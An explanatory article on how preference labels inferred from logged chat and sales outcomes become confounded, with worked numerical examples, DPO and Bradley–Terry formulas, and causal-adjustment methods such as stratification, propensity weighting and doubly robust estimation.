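# Confounding in preference labels inferred from logged conversation outcomes

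## How logged conversation outcomes become preference labels

Companies that sell, support or counsel over chat usually keep two records of every conversation: the transcript and the result. The result, or outcome label, may be a sale, a resolved issue, a renewed contract or a star rating. Language models learn well from examples of better and worse text, so the two records together look like free training data. A company can mark what its agents said in successful conversations as preferred, mark what they said in the others as dispreferred, and train a model on the contrast. (An agent here is whoever serves the customer, whether a person or an AI system.)

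A phrase can appear in successful conversations without having helped any of them succeed. Something else may have caused both the phrase and the success. Statisticians call this common cause a confounder, and the false impression it creates confounding. A model trained on confounded labels learns phrases that occur alongside success but don't contribute to it, or even make it less likely.

### One chat, from transcript to trained model

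In an invented support chat, Maya, who runs a small shop, tells the maker of her bookkeeping software that she cannot export her invoices. The human agent, Tom, opens her account, notices that a permission is off, and replies, "This is a quick fix." He tells her which box to tick. She ticks it, thanks him and leaves, and the company stores the transcript with the entry "resolved: 1".

The same morning, Paul sends the same complaint in almost the same words. His agent, Ines, opens his account and finds a damaged database. She writes, "I'll need to look into this," and hands the case to the engineers. Three days later the case is still open, and the company stores "resolved: 0".

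Some weeks on, an engineer runs a script that looks for chats that began alike and ended differently. It finds these two and turns them into an outcome-derived preference pair: for a customer who cannot export invoices, Tom's reply is the preferred one and Ines's the dispreferred one. Nobody has read the two replies and judged them. (Sometimes nobody has recorded the outcome either, and a model infers it from the customer's last messages, as the feedback parser of Fin, a commercial AI support agent, does.)

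The company then trains a reward model on a large set of such pairs. The reward model takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score, which the company uses to train its language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Alternatively, the company can train the language model directly on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). With either method, the deployed model becomes more likely to tell a customer with a damaged database that this is a quick fix.

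### The formulas

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out both routes. They share a starting point in the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns scores into the probability of winning a comparison:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the reply, $y_w$ the winning reply, $y_l$ the losing one, and $r$ the score. The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply that scores 1.6 points higher than the other wins about 83% of the time.

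Training a reward model means finding scores that make the observed winners likely. The loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them. The language model, written $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, then trains to maximize

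$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's replies. The second is a penalty for differing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

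DPO rests on the fact that this last problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies each reply's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalizing sum $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley–Terry loss and the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because both replies answer the same $x$. What remains is a loss on the language model alone. With the shorthand $h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the score that the language model implicitly gives a reply, it reads

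$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The fraction inside $h_\theta$ measures how much more likely the reply has become than under the reference model. Minimizing the loss makes winners more likely and losers less likely.

The cancellation requires both replies to share the same $x$, but replies from two logged conversations have different ones. Suppose the winning reply went to an easy customer and the losing reply to a hard one. A reward model that receives the two conversations separately can give the hard one a low score whatever the reply, and that low score drops out later when the model ranks several replies to the same customer. DPO cannot learn such a baseline because the probabilities of all possible replies to a customer must add up to one, so training cannot raise them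 all together. It therefore credits the easy customer's advantage to the wording of the reply. If the script files both replies under a single prompt, as it did with Maya and Paul, the reward model cannot learn a separate baseline for each customer either.

Neither formula depends on where the pairs came from. OpenAI offers DPO fine-tuning to any paying customer, and its developer guide says the model learns to replicate the preference patterns in the comparison data.

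### Four ways to attach the label

The simplest variant gives the whole conversation one label. Every line that Tom wrote, from greeting to goodbye, then counts as part of a success. *SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor, 2025) gives each synthetic conversation one sale-or-no-sale label and uses a model that re-estimates the chance of a sale after every turn. A single reply can also get its own label if the customer reacts to it directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected the heart emojis that users of Meta's chatbot attached to individual responses. It used them to build a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history and a yes-or-no label, and trained a classifier to predict the heart. The classifier's output serves as the reward, and the design uses no pairs.

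Pairing replies from similar conversation states is more careful, since it compares what two agents did at the same point. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) trained a sales agent on 190,000 such pairs, preferring the turn that came before progress to the one that came before a stall or an exit. The comparison is sound only if the states really are similar, which may not be true even when two transcripts match as closely as Maya's and Paul's.

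When the outcome is a number, such as a rating or a rate, a company can fit a regression to it. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) trained a classifier to pick the better of two news headlines from the same experiment. Where he had only a single headline and its click-through rate, he trained a model to predict the rate by least squares. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes an extension to dialogue, in which a model $F$ learns to predict the reward of a conversation segment and a reply's score is the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of resolving Maya's chat rises from 0.60 before Tom's reply to 0.80 after it, the reply scores 0.20. In logged human conversations, however, that change mixes the reply's effect with what the reply reveals about the situation. "This is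 a quick fix" may have calmed Maya down, or it may only have revealed that Tom had seen something easy on his screen.

Imitation selects replies by who wrote them instead of comparing them with other replies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant for support staff. Its maker fine-tuned it on conversations labeled with resolution and handling time, and also flagged the agents whom the client firm considered top performers. When replies are selected this way, all of a top performer's replies become examples to copy, including those in chats that went badly. A looser form of imitation uses any recorded human reply as the reference. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained a support agent this way on 4,270 historical conversations, though, as its title indicates, such references can be unreliable.

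### Why firms want these labels

The first reason to infer labels from logged outcomes is cost. Loghmani points out that controlled experiments are expensive and often infeasible, while historical logs already exist and mostly go unused. The second reason is scale. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Fin, a system owned by the software company Intercom, handled over two million customer conversations a week, too many to pay annotators to judge. It also reported that Intercom had trained a new model for Fin by reinforcement learning grounded in real resolution outcomes. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* calls this a flywheel, in which the deployed system generates the data for its successor.

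The labels also measure something the firm cares about. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolved interaction, so its outcome label closely tracks what it bills. At launch, it advertised a resolution rate two percentage points higher than that of the best general models it had tested, a difference it considered very valuable to large customers. If learning which replies precede success can produce part of such a gain, a firm has a strong incentive to try it.

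According to Doyle (2025), in Intercom's help pages, the company's training data come from its AI agent's own logs and exclude conversations with human agents. This matters for confounding because an AI agent's reply depends only on the model's input and the random sampling of words. A company that stores the full input therefore has, in principle, a record of everything that shaped the reply apart from the sampling. A human agent's reply can depend on what is on their screen, what a colleague told them at lunch and how tired they are, and the logs are unlikely to record all of this.

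The usual alternative to inferring labels from outcomes is to pay people to compare answers. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, a model writes two answers to one prompt and a human labeler picks the better one. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method, the vendor Scale AI received written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) notes that labelers generally get detailed guidance on which styles or values to prioritize. They still often disagree, and Han and colleagues object that expert annotators following guidelines may not share ordinary users' preferences. A labeler reading Tom's and Ines's replies would also not know whether the invoices ever came out.

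When an annotator compares two answers, both respond to the same prompt and are judged by the same person, so neither can win because its user was easier to satisfy. Logged outcomes lack this protection, so they are normally confounded by differences between users and prompts. Annotated preferences can be confounded too. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that in many preference datasets, users write their own prompts and then rate the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on such data may learn to favor jargon in general.

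### The causal vocabulary

Tom could send reply $a$, "This is a quick fix," or reply $b$, "I'll need to look into this." Each reply has a potential outcome, $Y(a)$ or $Y(b)$, which is the result Maya's chat would have had if Tom had sent that reply. A value of 1 means resolved. Tom sent $a$, so the company knows that $Y(a) = 1$ and will never observe $Y(b)$. But if he had sent $b$ and then told Maya to tick the same box, the invoices would presumably have come out the same. In that case $Y(b) = 1$ too, and the choice of phrase made no difference to whether her chat was resolved.

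The confounder is the ease of the fault. Easy faults lead agents to say "quick fix", and they also get resolved. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from ease to the phrase and another from ease to the outcome. A third arrow, from the phrase to the outcome, is in dispute. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard term "backdoor path" for the route from the phrase back to the confounder and on to the outcome. This path makes the phrase and the outcome correlate whether or not the phrase affects the outcome.

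A hypothetical example shows how large the confounding can be. Suppose there are 1,000 chats, half about easy faults and half about hard ones. Agents resolve 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones. They say "This is a quick fix" in 400 of the easy chats and 100 of the hard ones, but the phrase has no effect on whether the fault is resolved.

| | Easy fault | Hard fault | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
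| With the phrase | 360 of 400 resolved (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |
| Without it | 90 of 100 resolved (90%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

Suppose a useless phrase appears to raise the resolution rate from 42% to 78%, and we build preference pairs by drawing each winner at random from the resolved chats and each loser from the unresolved ones. Among pairs in which only one chat contains the phrase, that chat wins 83% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with the phrase as its only feature therefore gives the phrase a score advantage of about 1.6 points, which equals the difference between the log odds of 78% and 42%. For any yes-or-no outcome, a reward model trained on pairs drawn this way learns the difference in log odds of success between chats with one reply and chats with the other, whatever caused that difference.

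If the company has a record of how hard each fault was to fix, it can correct for that difficulty using backdoor adjustment, which Pryzant and colleagues describe. The company groups the chats by the confounder, compares chats with and without the phrase within each group, and averages the differences over the groups. In this example, the difference is zero in both groups. But Tom saw on his screen how easy the fault was to fix, and the transcript doesn't record that.

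Randomization removes this confounding without a record of which faults were easy or hard. If the chat software picks at random which of the two replies the agent sends, each reply goes to about 250 easy and 250 hard faults, and both have a 60% resolution rate. Randomization also roughly balances the confounders that nobody has thought of.

Overlap means that every kind of conversation has some chance both of containing the phrase and of lacking it. If no agent ever says "quick fix" to a customer with a damaged database, the logs contain no comparison for those chats, and no formula can supply one. An instrument is a source of variation that acts somewhat like the coin. For example, an update to the chat software might move "This is a quick fix" to the top of the saved-replies menu, but only for agents with even staff numbers. The update changes how often agents use the phrase, is unrelated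 to the customers' faults, and, provided it changed nothing else, affects resolution only through what agents say. Dividing the difference in resolution between even and odd agents by their difference in use of the phrase then estimates the phrase's effect in the chats where the menu changed whether agents used it. In a supplementary analysis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly used the rollout of the AI assistant across a team as an instrument for the date on which each agent got it.

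### What a label should measure

A trustworthy label on a pair of replies has to give the sign, and ideally the size, of one quantity:

$$\tau(s; a, b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a) - Y(b) \mid S = s\,\big]$$

This is the difference in expected outcome between sending $a$ and sending $b$ in the same conversation state $s$. The state covers everything that happened before the reply, including what Tom saw on his screen. The expectation is over all customers who might be in that state and all the ways the chat might continue.

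Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list the conditions under which such a quantity can be recovered from observed data. They wrote these conditions for preference labels, but the same conditions apply here. The recorded outcome must be the potential outcome of the reply the agent sent (consistency). Within a given state, the choice of reply must be unrelated to the potential outcomes (unconfoundedness), and each reply must have some chance of occurring (overlap). If all three conditions hold, the success rate among logged chats in state $s$ with reply $a$ equals the expected value of $Y(a)$ in that state, and a simple comparison of rates gives $\tau$.

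This can work even if many individual labels are wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides which reply each chat gets, and $a$ truly resolves 62% of chats against 60% for $b$. Among pairs with one success and one failure, $a$ is the success only about 52% of the time, so nearly half of the labels favor the worse reply. These errors are noise, which averages out with more data. The 83% in the table is biased, so more chats would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

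Predicting whether a chat will end well doesn't require a causal estimate. A company can use any regularity that persists, and "This is a quick fix" is an excellent predictor because it reflects what the agent has seen. *SalesLoop* (2026), a system that ranks sales leads, included a baseline model trained by DPO on pairs of converted and non-converted leads. The winner and loser in each pair were different customers by design, which is fine for predicting who will sign up within 30 days. Finding the customers whom a phone call would win over does require a causal estimate. Nandakishor acknowledges that his sales model identifies correlations between conversation patterns and outcomes and has limited capability to determine causality.

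The trouble starts when someone uses the predictor to choose the words. Loghmani imagines a rental platform where listings with "affordable" in the title get more reservations because they are cheap. The word predicts bookings, but a model that learns to write titles from the same records may add it to the title of a luxury riverside property.

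## When the customer explains both the phrase and the outcome

A customer who calls to ask which plan covers three users is closer to buying than one who asks whether the product works at all, and a sensible agent talks to them differently. This is an example of customer selection, meaning differences between customers that affect both what agents say to them and how the conversation ends.

This confounding also affects conversations with AI agents. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a researcher randomly assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The therapist steers the conversation back to civility, while the troll responds with an insult and the conflict escalates. The researcher randomized the chatbot's instructions, but the chatbot's later replies depend on the user.

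### A useless phrase that seems to sell

Suppose a company logs 1,000 sales calls. Half the callers are ready to buy, and 60% of them do. The other half are doubtful, and 10% of them buy. Agents say "Most people pick the annual plan" to 80% of the ready callers and 20% of the doubtful ones, and the phrase has no effect on whether anyone buys.

| | Ready callers | Doubtful callers | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
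| With the phrase | 240 of 400 bought (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Without it | 60 of 100 bought (60%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Suppose a script pairs every sold call, as the winner, with every lost call, as the loser. The 350 sold calls and 650 lost calls make 227,500 pairs. Only the winner contains the phrase in 250 × 400 = 100,000 of them, and only the loser does in 100 × 250 = 25,000. The remaining pairs have the phrase in both calls or in neither, so they carry no information about it.

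Take a Bradley–Terry model with a single feature, which gives a call $w$ points if it contains the phrase and none otherwise. Leaving out a constant, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -100{,}000\,\log\sigma(w) \;-\; 25{,}000\,\log\sigma(-w)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $100{,}000\,(1-\sigma(w)) = 25{,}000\,\sigma(w)$, so $\sigma(w) = 0.8$ and $w = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The general case works the same way. If $n_1$ calls contain the phrase and sell at rate $p_1$, and $n_0$ calls lack it and sell at rate $p_0$, the phrase wins $n_1p_1 \cdot n_0(1-p_0)$ pairs and loses $n_0p_0 \cdot n_1(1-p_1)$. The call counts cancel, and the best score is the log odds ratio:

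$$w^* = \ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)} = \ln\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.5} = \ln 4$$

If the script pairs only callers of the same kind, the phrase's score falls to zero. Among ready callers, the phrase wins 240 × 40 = 9,600 pairs and loses 60 × 160 = 9,600. Among doubtful callers, it wins 10 × 360 = 3,600 and loses 40 × 90 = 3,600, so $\sigma(w) = 0.5$ and $w = 0$ in both groups. The false score comes entirely from the 145,000 pairs that mix the two kinds of caller. In 135,000 of those, a ready caller who bought beats a doubtful one who didn't.

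A reward model could be trained on all the pairs and still score the phrase correctly if it also received a marker for readiness. It would then give $\ln 13.5 \approx 2.60$ points to readiness and none to the phrase. DPO would still credit the phrase, since it cannot learn a baseline for each caller.

Selection can also hide a phrase's benefit. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) describes this pattern in remedial training that an employer requires of its weakest workers. Those who took it earn less than those who didn't, so a plain comparison understates how much the training helped them. Reassurance can show the same pattern in sales calls. Suppose agents say "You can cancel at any time" to 80% of the doubtful callers and 20% of the ready ones, and it raises each group's chance of buying by ten points. Calls with the phrase then end in a sale 30% of the time, and calls without it 50%. The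 phrase gets a score of −0.85, and a model trained on the pairs learns to avoid it, although saying it to everyone rather than no one would raise sales from 35% to 45%.

### Adjusting for what the company has recorded

Let $T_i = 1$ if call $i$ contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, let $Y_i$ be the outcome, and let $X_i$ stand for what the company knew about the caller before the phrase, such as past purchases or the advertisement that prompted the call. Stratification is backdoor adjustment with each group's difference weighted by the group's size:

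$$\hat\tau = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{n}\,\big(\bar Y_{1,x} - \bar Y_{0,x}\big)$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of calls in group $x$, and $\bar Y_{1,x}$ and $\bar Y_{0,x}$ are its sale rates with and without the phrase. For the annual-plan phrase this is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.60) + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.10) = 0. Every group needs calls with the phrase and calls without it, but ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of calls. The tutorial *Causal inference from observational data in neurosurgical studies* recommends regression in that case. Regression compensates for groups with few calls by assuming a formula for how the traits relate to the outcome.

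Another way to deal with many traits is to reduce them to one number, the propensity $e(x) = P(T=1 \mid X=x)$. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among cases with equal propensity, the recorded traits no longer differ between those that got the treatment and those that didn't. Analysts can therefore stratify on the propensity alone, and *The performance of different propensity-score methods for estimating differences in proportions* gives five groups of about equal size as the most common way to do so. Another option is to weight each call by the inverse of the probability of what the agent did:

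$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{T_i\,Y_i}{\hat e(X_i)}, \qquad \hat\mu_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(1-T_i)\,Y_i}{1-\hat e(X_i)}$$

The weighted sale rates estimate what would happen if agents always or never said the phrase. Each of the 10 sales to doubtful callers who heard it counts five times, because only a fifth of doubtful callers heard it. With the phrase, the weighted total is 240/0.8 + 10/0.2 = 350 sales in 1,000 calls, or 35%. Without it, the total is 60/0.2 + 40/0.8 = 350, so the estimated effect is zero. In preference training, a company can weight each pair by the product of its two calls' weights, which also gives the phrase a score of zero.

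Weighting relies on correct propensities. The standard textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces the method in its chapter on randomized experiments, where the experimenter sets the probabilities. With call logs, an analyst has to estimate them. Even correct propensities make the estimate unstable when they are small. If agents said the phrase to only five of the doubtful callers, or 1%, each of those calls would count a hundred times, and one extra sale among them would raise the estimated sale rate by ten points.

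Doubly robust estimation combines a propensity model with an outcome model $\hat m_1(x)$, which predicts the chance of a sale when the agent says the phrase. The estimator, which *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* derives, starts from the prediction and corrects it by the weighted errors:

$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat m_1(X_i) + \frac{T_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat m_1(X_i)\big)}{\hat e(X_i)}\right]$$

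Suppose the outcome model ignores readiness and predicts a 50% chance of purchase for every caller. Ready callers who heard the phrase made 240 purchases, against a predicted 200, and doubtful callers who heard it made 10, against a predicted 50. With correct propensities, the correction is 40/0.8 − 40/0.2 = −150 sales per 1,000 calls, which lowers the estimate from 50% to the correct 35%. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensity model wrongly gives every caller a 50% chance of hearing the phrase, the estimate is still 35%, because the outcome model's errors sum to zero within each group however they are weighted.

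One correct model is therefore enough. If both models ignore readiness, the estimates are 50% with the phrase and 20% without, and the whole false effect returns. *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* warns that when both models are wrong, the combined estimate may be even further off than one from a simpler method. A second model also can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, list measuring all relevant traits as a separate requirement.

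All these methods need that requirement to hold, along with overlap, and they need $X$ to come before the phrase. A caller may ask about delivery dates because they heard about the annual plan, and adjusting for the question would then remove part of the effect the company wants to measure. The methods also assume that what an agent says in one call doesn't affect the outcomes of other calls, which may be false if two callers work in the same office.

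### Reading intent from earlier messages

Few customer databases record whether a customer was ready to buy, but the log contains what the customer said before the phrase, and it seems natural to infer readiness from that. In *Text and Causal Inference*, Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020) reviewed studies that use text this way and identified their underlying assumption that an analyst can use text to measure the hidden confounder well enough to adjust for it.

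How well is well enough? Suppose a classifier reads the opening of each of the 1,000 calls and marks the caller as ready or doubtful, with errors that have nothing to do with the phrase or the sale. Stratifying on its marks leaves this much of the original gap of 30 points:

| Callers marked correctly | Apparent effect of the useless phrase |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 30 points |
| 80% | 22 points |
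| 90% | 14 points |
| 95% | 8 points |
| 100% | 0 points |

A classifier that is right nine times in ten still leaves nearly half the bias. This is because, among callers it marks as doubtful, those who heard the phrase are disproportionately ready callers it misclassified, and they go on to buy.

If the company knows how often the classifier errs, and in which direction, it can correct the resulting bias mathematically. *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) gives a correction that works even when the true variable is unobserved in the data under study. The company must still get the error rates from elsewhere, perhaps from a survey that asked some callers how close they were to a decision. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) instead uses two imperfect measurements of the hidden trait, and needs no error rates. Roughly, both measurements must depend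 on the trait, and they must be unrelated to each other once the trait is held fixed. Two classifiers applied to the same opening sentence will probably make similar errors and fail the second condition. A measurement from last month's emails and another from today's call are more likely to meet it.

Weld, West and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, tested text adjustment on data where they knew the true effect. They took the posting histories of 8,000 Reddit users, split the users at random into two classes, and inserted posts about illness into the histories of one class. They made each user's chances of an invented treatment and outcome depend on the class, so all the confounding was present in the text. In one test, the treatment greatly helped one class and equally harmed the other, so the true average effect was zero. Eight of the nine methods reported an average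 effect significantly different from zero.

In another test, Weld and colleagues made the treated and untreated users less alike. Their propensity models became more accurate but their effect estimates got worse, because an accurate propensity model can mean that the two groups have little overlap. For the same reason, a company should worry if it can predict from the transcript exactly when agents will say a phrase. The nine methods predate today's language models, which would be unlikely to miss a post about leukemia, but even better language models cannot recover information the text never contained.

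Fresh and Shin say the earlier conversation would be sufficient if, among conversations with the same history, the next message were as good as random. They call this condition sequential ignorability and doubt that it usually holds, because the recorded history may miss the respondent's beliefs, engagement or conversational style. But such a trait confounds only if it also affects the agent's choice of words by some route that the record leaves out. In their diagram, the trait shapes the respondent's messages, the messages make up the history, and the history shapes the reply. Holding the complete history fixed blocks that path, even if the trait is unobserved.

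The company therefore has to record everything the agent knew, but not everything that affects whether the customer buys. A caller whose budget was approved that morning, and who gave no hint of it, is more likely to buy but no more likely to hear the phrase. If the caller's voice brightened when the agent mentioned prices, the agent may have acted on that change in tone, which the transcript doesn't include. For a text-only AI agent, the full stored input covers everything the agent knew. For human agents, an analyst can calculate how strong an unrecorded trait would have to be to explain away an adjusted estimate, but can't determine whether such a trait exists.

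Even a complete history is hard to use because, as Fresh and Shin point out, nearly every history is unique. The log therefore rarely contains a second conversation with the same history and a different reply. The company must use a classifier or an embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes a text) to treat similar histories as equal. Any information the classifier or embedding leaves out can confound the comparison again.

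### Adjustment inside preference learning

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, build the adjustment into DPO itself. Their confounder $U$ is a recorded context. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of annotated answers from the AI company Anthropic, it is the annotators' task: some sought help and rewarded helpful answers, while others probed for unsafe behavior and rewarded harmless ones. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments with a winner inferred from users' votes, it is the forum, one of 18. The method, Causal DPO, aims at

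$$P\big(L \mid do(x, y_1, y_2)\big) = \sum_u P(L \mid x, y_1, y_2, u)\,P(u)$$

where $L$ records which reply won, and $do(\cdot)$ means that somebody set the prompt and the replies instead of merely observing them. This is stratification again, with each context weighted by how common it is overall.

The formula calls for win rates among pairs that came from each context, but the published training algorithm draws contexts at random for each batch of pairs, inserts each one into the prompts, and averages the DPO loss over them. A pair keeps its recorded winner whichever context the algorithm inserts, so a vote from a forum on anthropology also counts as a vote from a forum on academic careers. In the sales example, this would amount to marking every caller "ready" or "doubtful" by coin toss. Among the callers marked "ready", about 50% would still buy with the phrase and 20% without it, so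 the phrase would keep its 1.39 points. Taken literally, the algorithm pushes a model toward the same confounded preferences as ordinary DPO.

Le and colleagues nonetheless report gains on three small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On SHP, the models scored the recorded winner higher in 59% to 61% of held-out pairs with DPO and in about 64% with Causal DPO. On HH-RLHF, the gains were 0.8 to 2.7 points. A larger language model also judged the trained models' answers against the recorded winners. Causal DPO's answers won more often than DPO's in five of six settings, by at most 2.2 points, and less often in the sixth.

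Every accuracy in those comparisons is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 pairs. If so, each figure has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than any of the gains on HH-RLHF. The held-out pairs also come from the same confounded source as the training pairs, so better accuracy on them is poor evidence that the adjustment removed the confounding. Successful adjustment can even lower accuracy, because a reward model that stops using the annual-plan phrase gets worse at predicting which of two calls ended in a sale. Neither dataset contains business outcomes. HH-RLHF contains annotators' judgments, and SHP contains Reddit votes, which are real reactions to text but very different from purchases.

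Le and colleagues' method requires the confounder to be recorded. CausalDPO, a recommendation method with almost the same name, tries to work without such a record. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model on logged choices to prefer items that users picked over items they passed by. They worry about influences such as a lockdown, which raises demand for both medical supplies and fitness gear and makes demand for one look like a sign of interest in the other. Their method clusters the training examples, treats the clusters as different circumstances, and penalizes the model when its outputs are distributed differently across clusters.

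Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.17% on data from Yelp, MovieLens and Book-Crossing, with conditions that changed between training and test. The improvement is from a low base. On Yelp, the right item appeared among the top ten suggestions 1.53% of the time, against 1.02% for the best competitor. The users' choices are real, but the test measures how well the method predicts them, and predicting a choice is different from changing it. An association can also be stable without being causal. If ready callers hear the annual-plan phrase more often in every season and every region, the same false effect will appear in every cluster when the data are grouped by season and region.

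Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined a confounder that comes from what users want from an answer. In a case study on HH-RLHF, some users care about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and each group tends to write a different type of prompt. A parameter $\rho$ sets how closely the type of prompt matches what the user cares about. At $\rho = 0.5$, the type of prompt is random and the confounding disappears. The reward models receive no labels for the type of prompt, since real data collection would not supply any.

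One of these models, called Multihead, follows the causal structure that the study assumes. It extracts features of the prompt and answer without regard to the user's objective, and uses the objective only to turn those features into a score. In sales terms, a reply contains the same amount of pressure whoever hears it, but whether the pressure helps depends on the kind of customer. The test set deliberately includes combinations that confounding makes rare, such as a user who cares about harmlessness and sends an ordinary request for help. A reward model that has confused the prompt with the preference goes wrong on these combinations, and held-out pairs from the original logs would contain few of them. Le and colleagues object that the study relies mainly on changing the data and offers no concrete correction that scales. The study, too, used annotated data, with synthetic labels for the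 combinations missing from the original, and no conversation outcomes.

Weighting and doubly robust estimation have also reached language model training. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, learn from single texts with numerical ratings. They estimate the average rating that a model $f$ would earn as

$$\hat V(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{P^f(X_i)}{P^R(X_i)}\,Y_i$$

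where $X_i$ is now a whole text, $P^f$ the probability that the model writes it, and $P^R$ the probability that a reader in the experiment received it. A text that the model would write twice as often as the experiment showed it counts double. Their doubly robust version adds an outcome model, in the same way as the formula for $\hat\mu_1$ above.

The estimate depends on $P^R$, which Lin and colleagues could know because the texts in their data were randomly assigned to readers. In one experiment, readers of randomly assembled passages about the Hong Kong protests rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support the protesters. To imitate severe confounding, Lin and colleagues flipped the sign of every rating in the data for the outcome model. A language model trained on that outcome model alone got significantly worse, but the doubly robust language model did not, because its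 weighted part still used the randomized ratings. GPT-4 judged the results, and even the human annotators who checked it agreed only weakly with one another, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a sales log, nobody knows $P^R$, the probability that a particular agent says a particular forty words to a particular caller, and most such replies occur only once. Lin and colleagues note that their method can still work without randomization if the outcome model's data include every confounder, but that this is rarely the case for text. Loghmani's DeconfoundLM removes the estimated influence of known confounders from the reward before training, so it also depends on the company having recorded them.

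## When agent assignment explains the outcome

Tom always opens a chat with "Happy to help!" and Ines with "Let me take a look." Neither adapts the greeting to the customer. The greeting can still falsely appear to affect the outcome if Tom gets easier chats than Ines. In that case, agent assignment, the process that decides which agent serves which customer, links the greeting to how easy the chat is.

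Suppose Ines is the better agent and the greetings make no difference. Tom works the general queue, where most faults are easy, while Ines belongs to a group that handles databases. After 1,000 chats each, their records look like this:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 720 of 800 resolved (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |
| Ines | 190 of 200 resolved (95%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |

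Ines has a higher resolution rate than Tom for both kinds of fault, yet Tom's overall rate is 27 percentage points higher. If a script pairs every resolved chat with every unresolved one, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those pairs scores "Happy to help!" about 1.2 higher than "Let me take a look."

### How some agents get the easier conversations

Working hours alone can give one agent better outcomes than another. At Crisis Text Line, volunteer counselors exchange text messages with people in distress at all hours. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, found that 28% of its conversations involved suicidal thoughts in the morning and 22% in the afternoon. They also found that 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m. came to a proper close, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m.; the rest trailed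 off when the texter stopped answering. Counselors who prefer nights will therefore tend to have better records, and the phrases common among them will tend to be associated with better outcomes.

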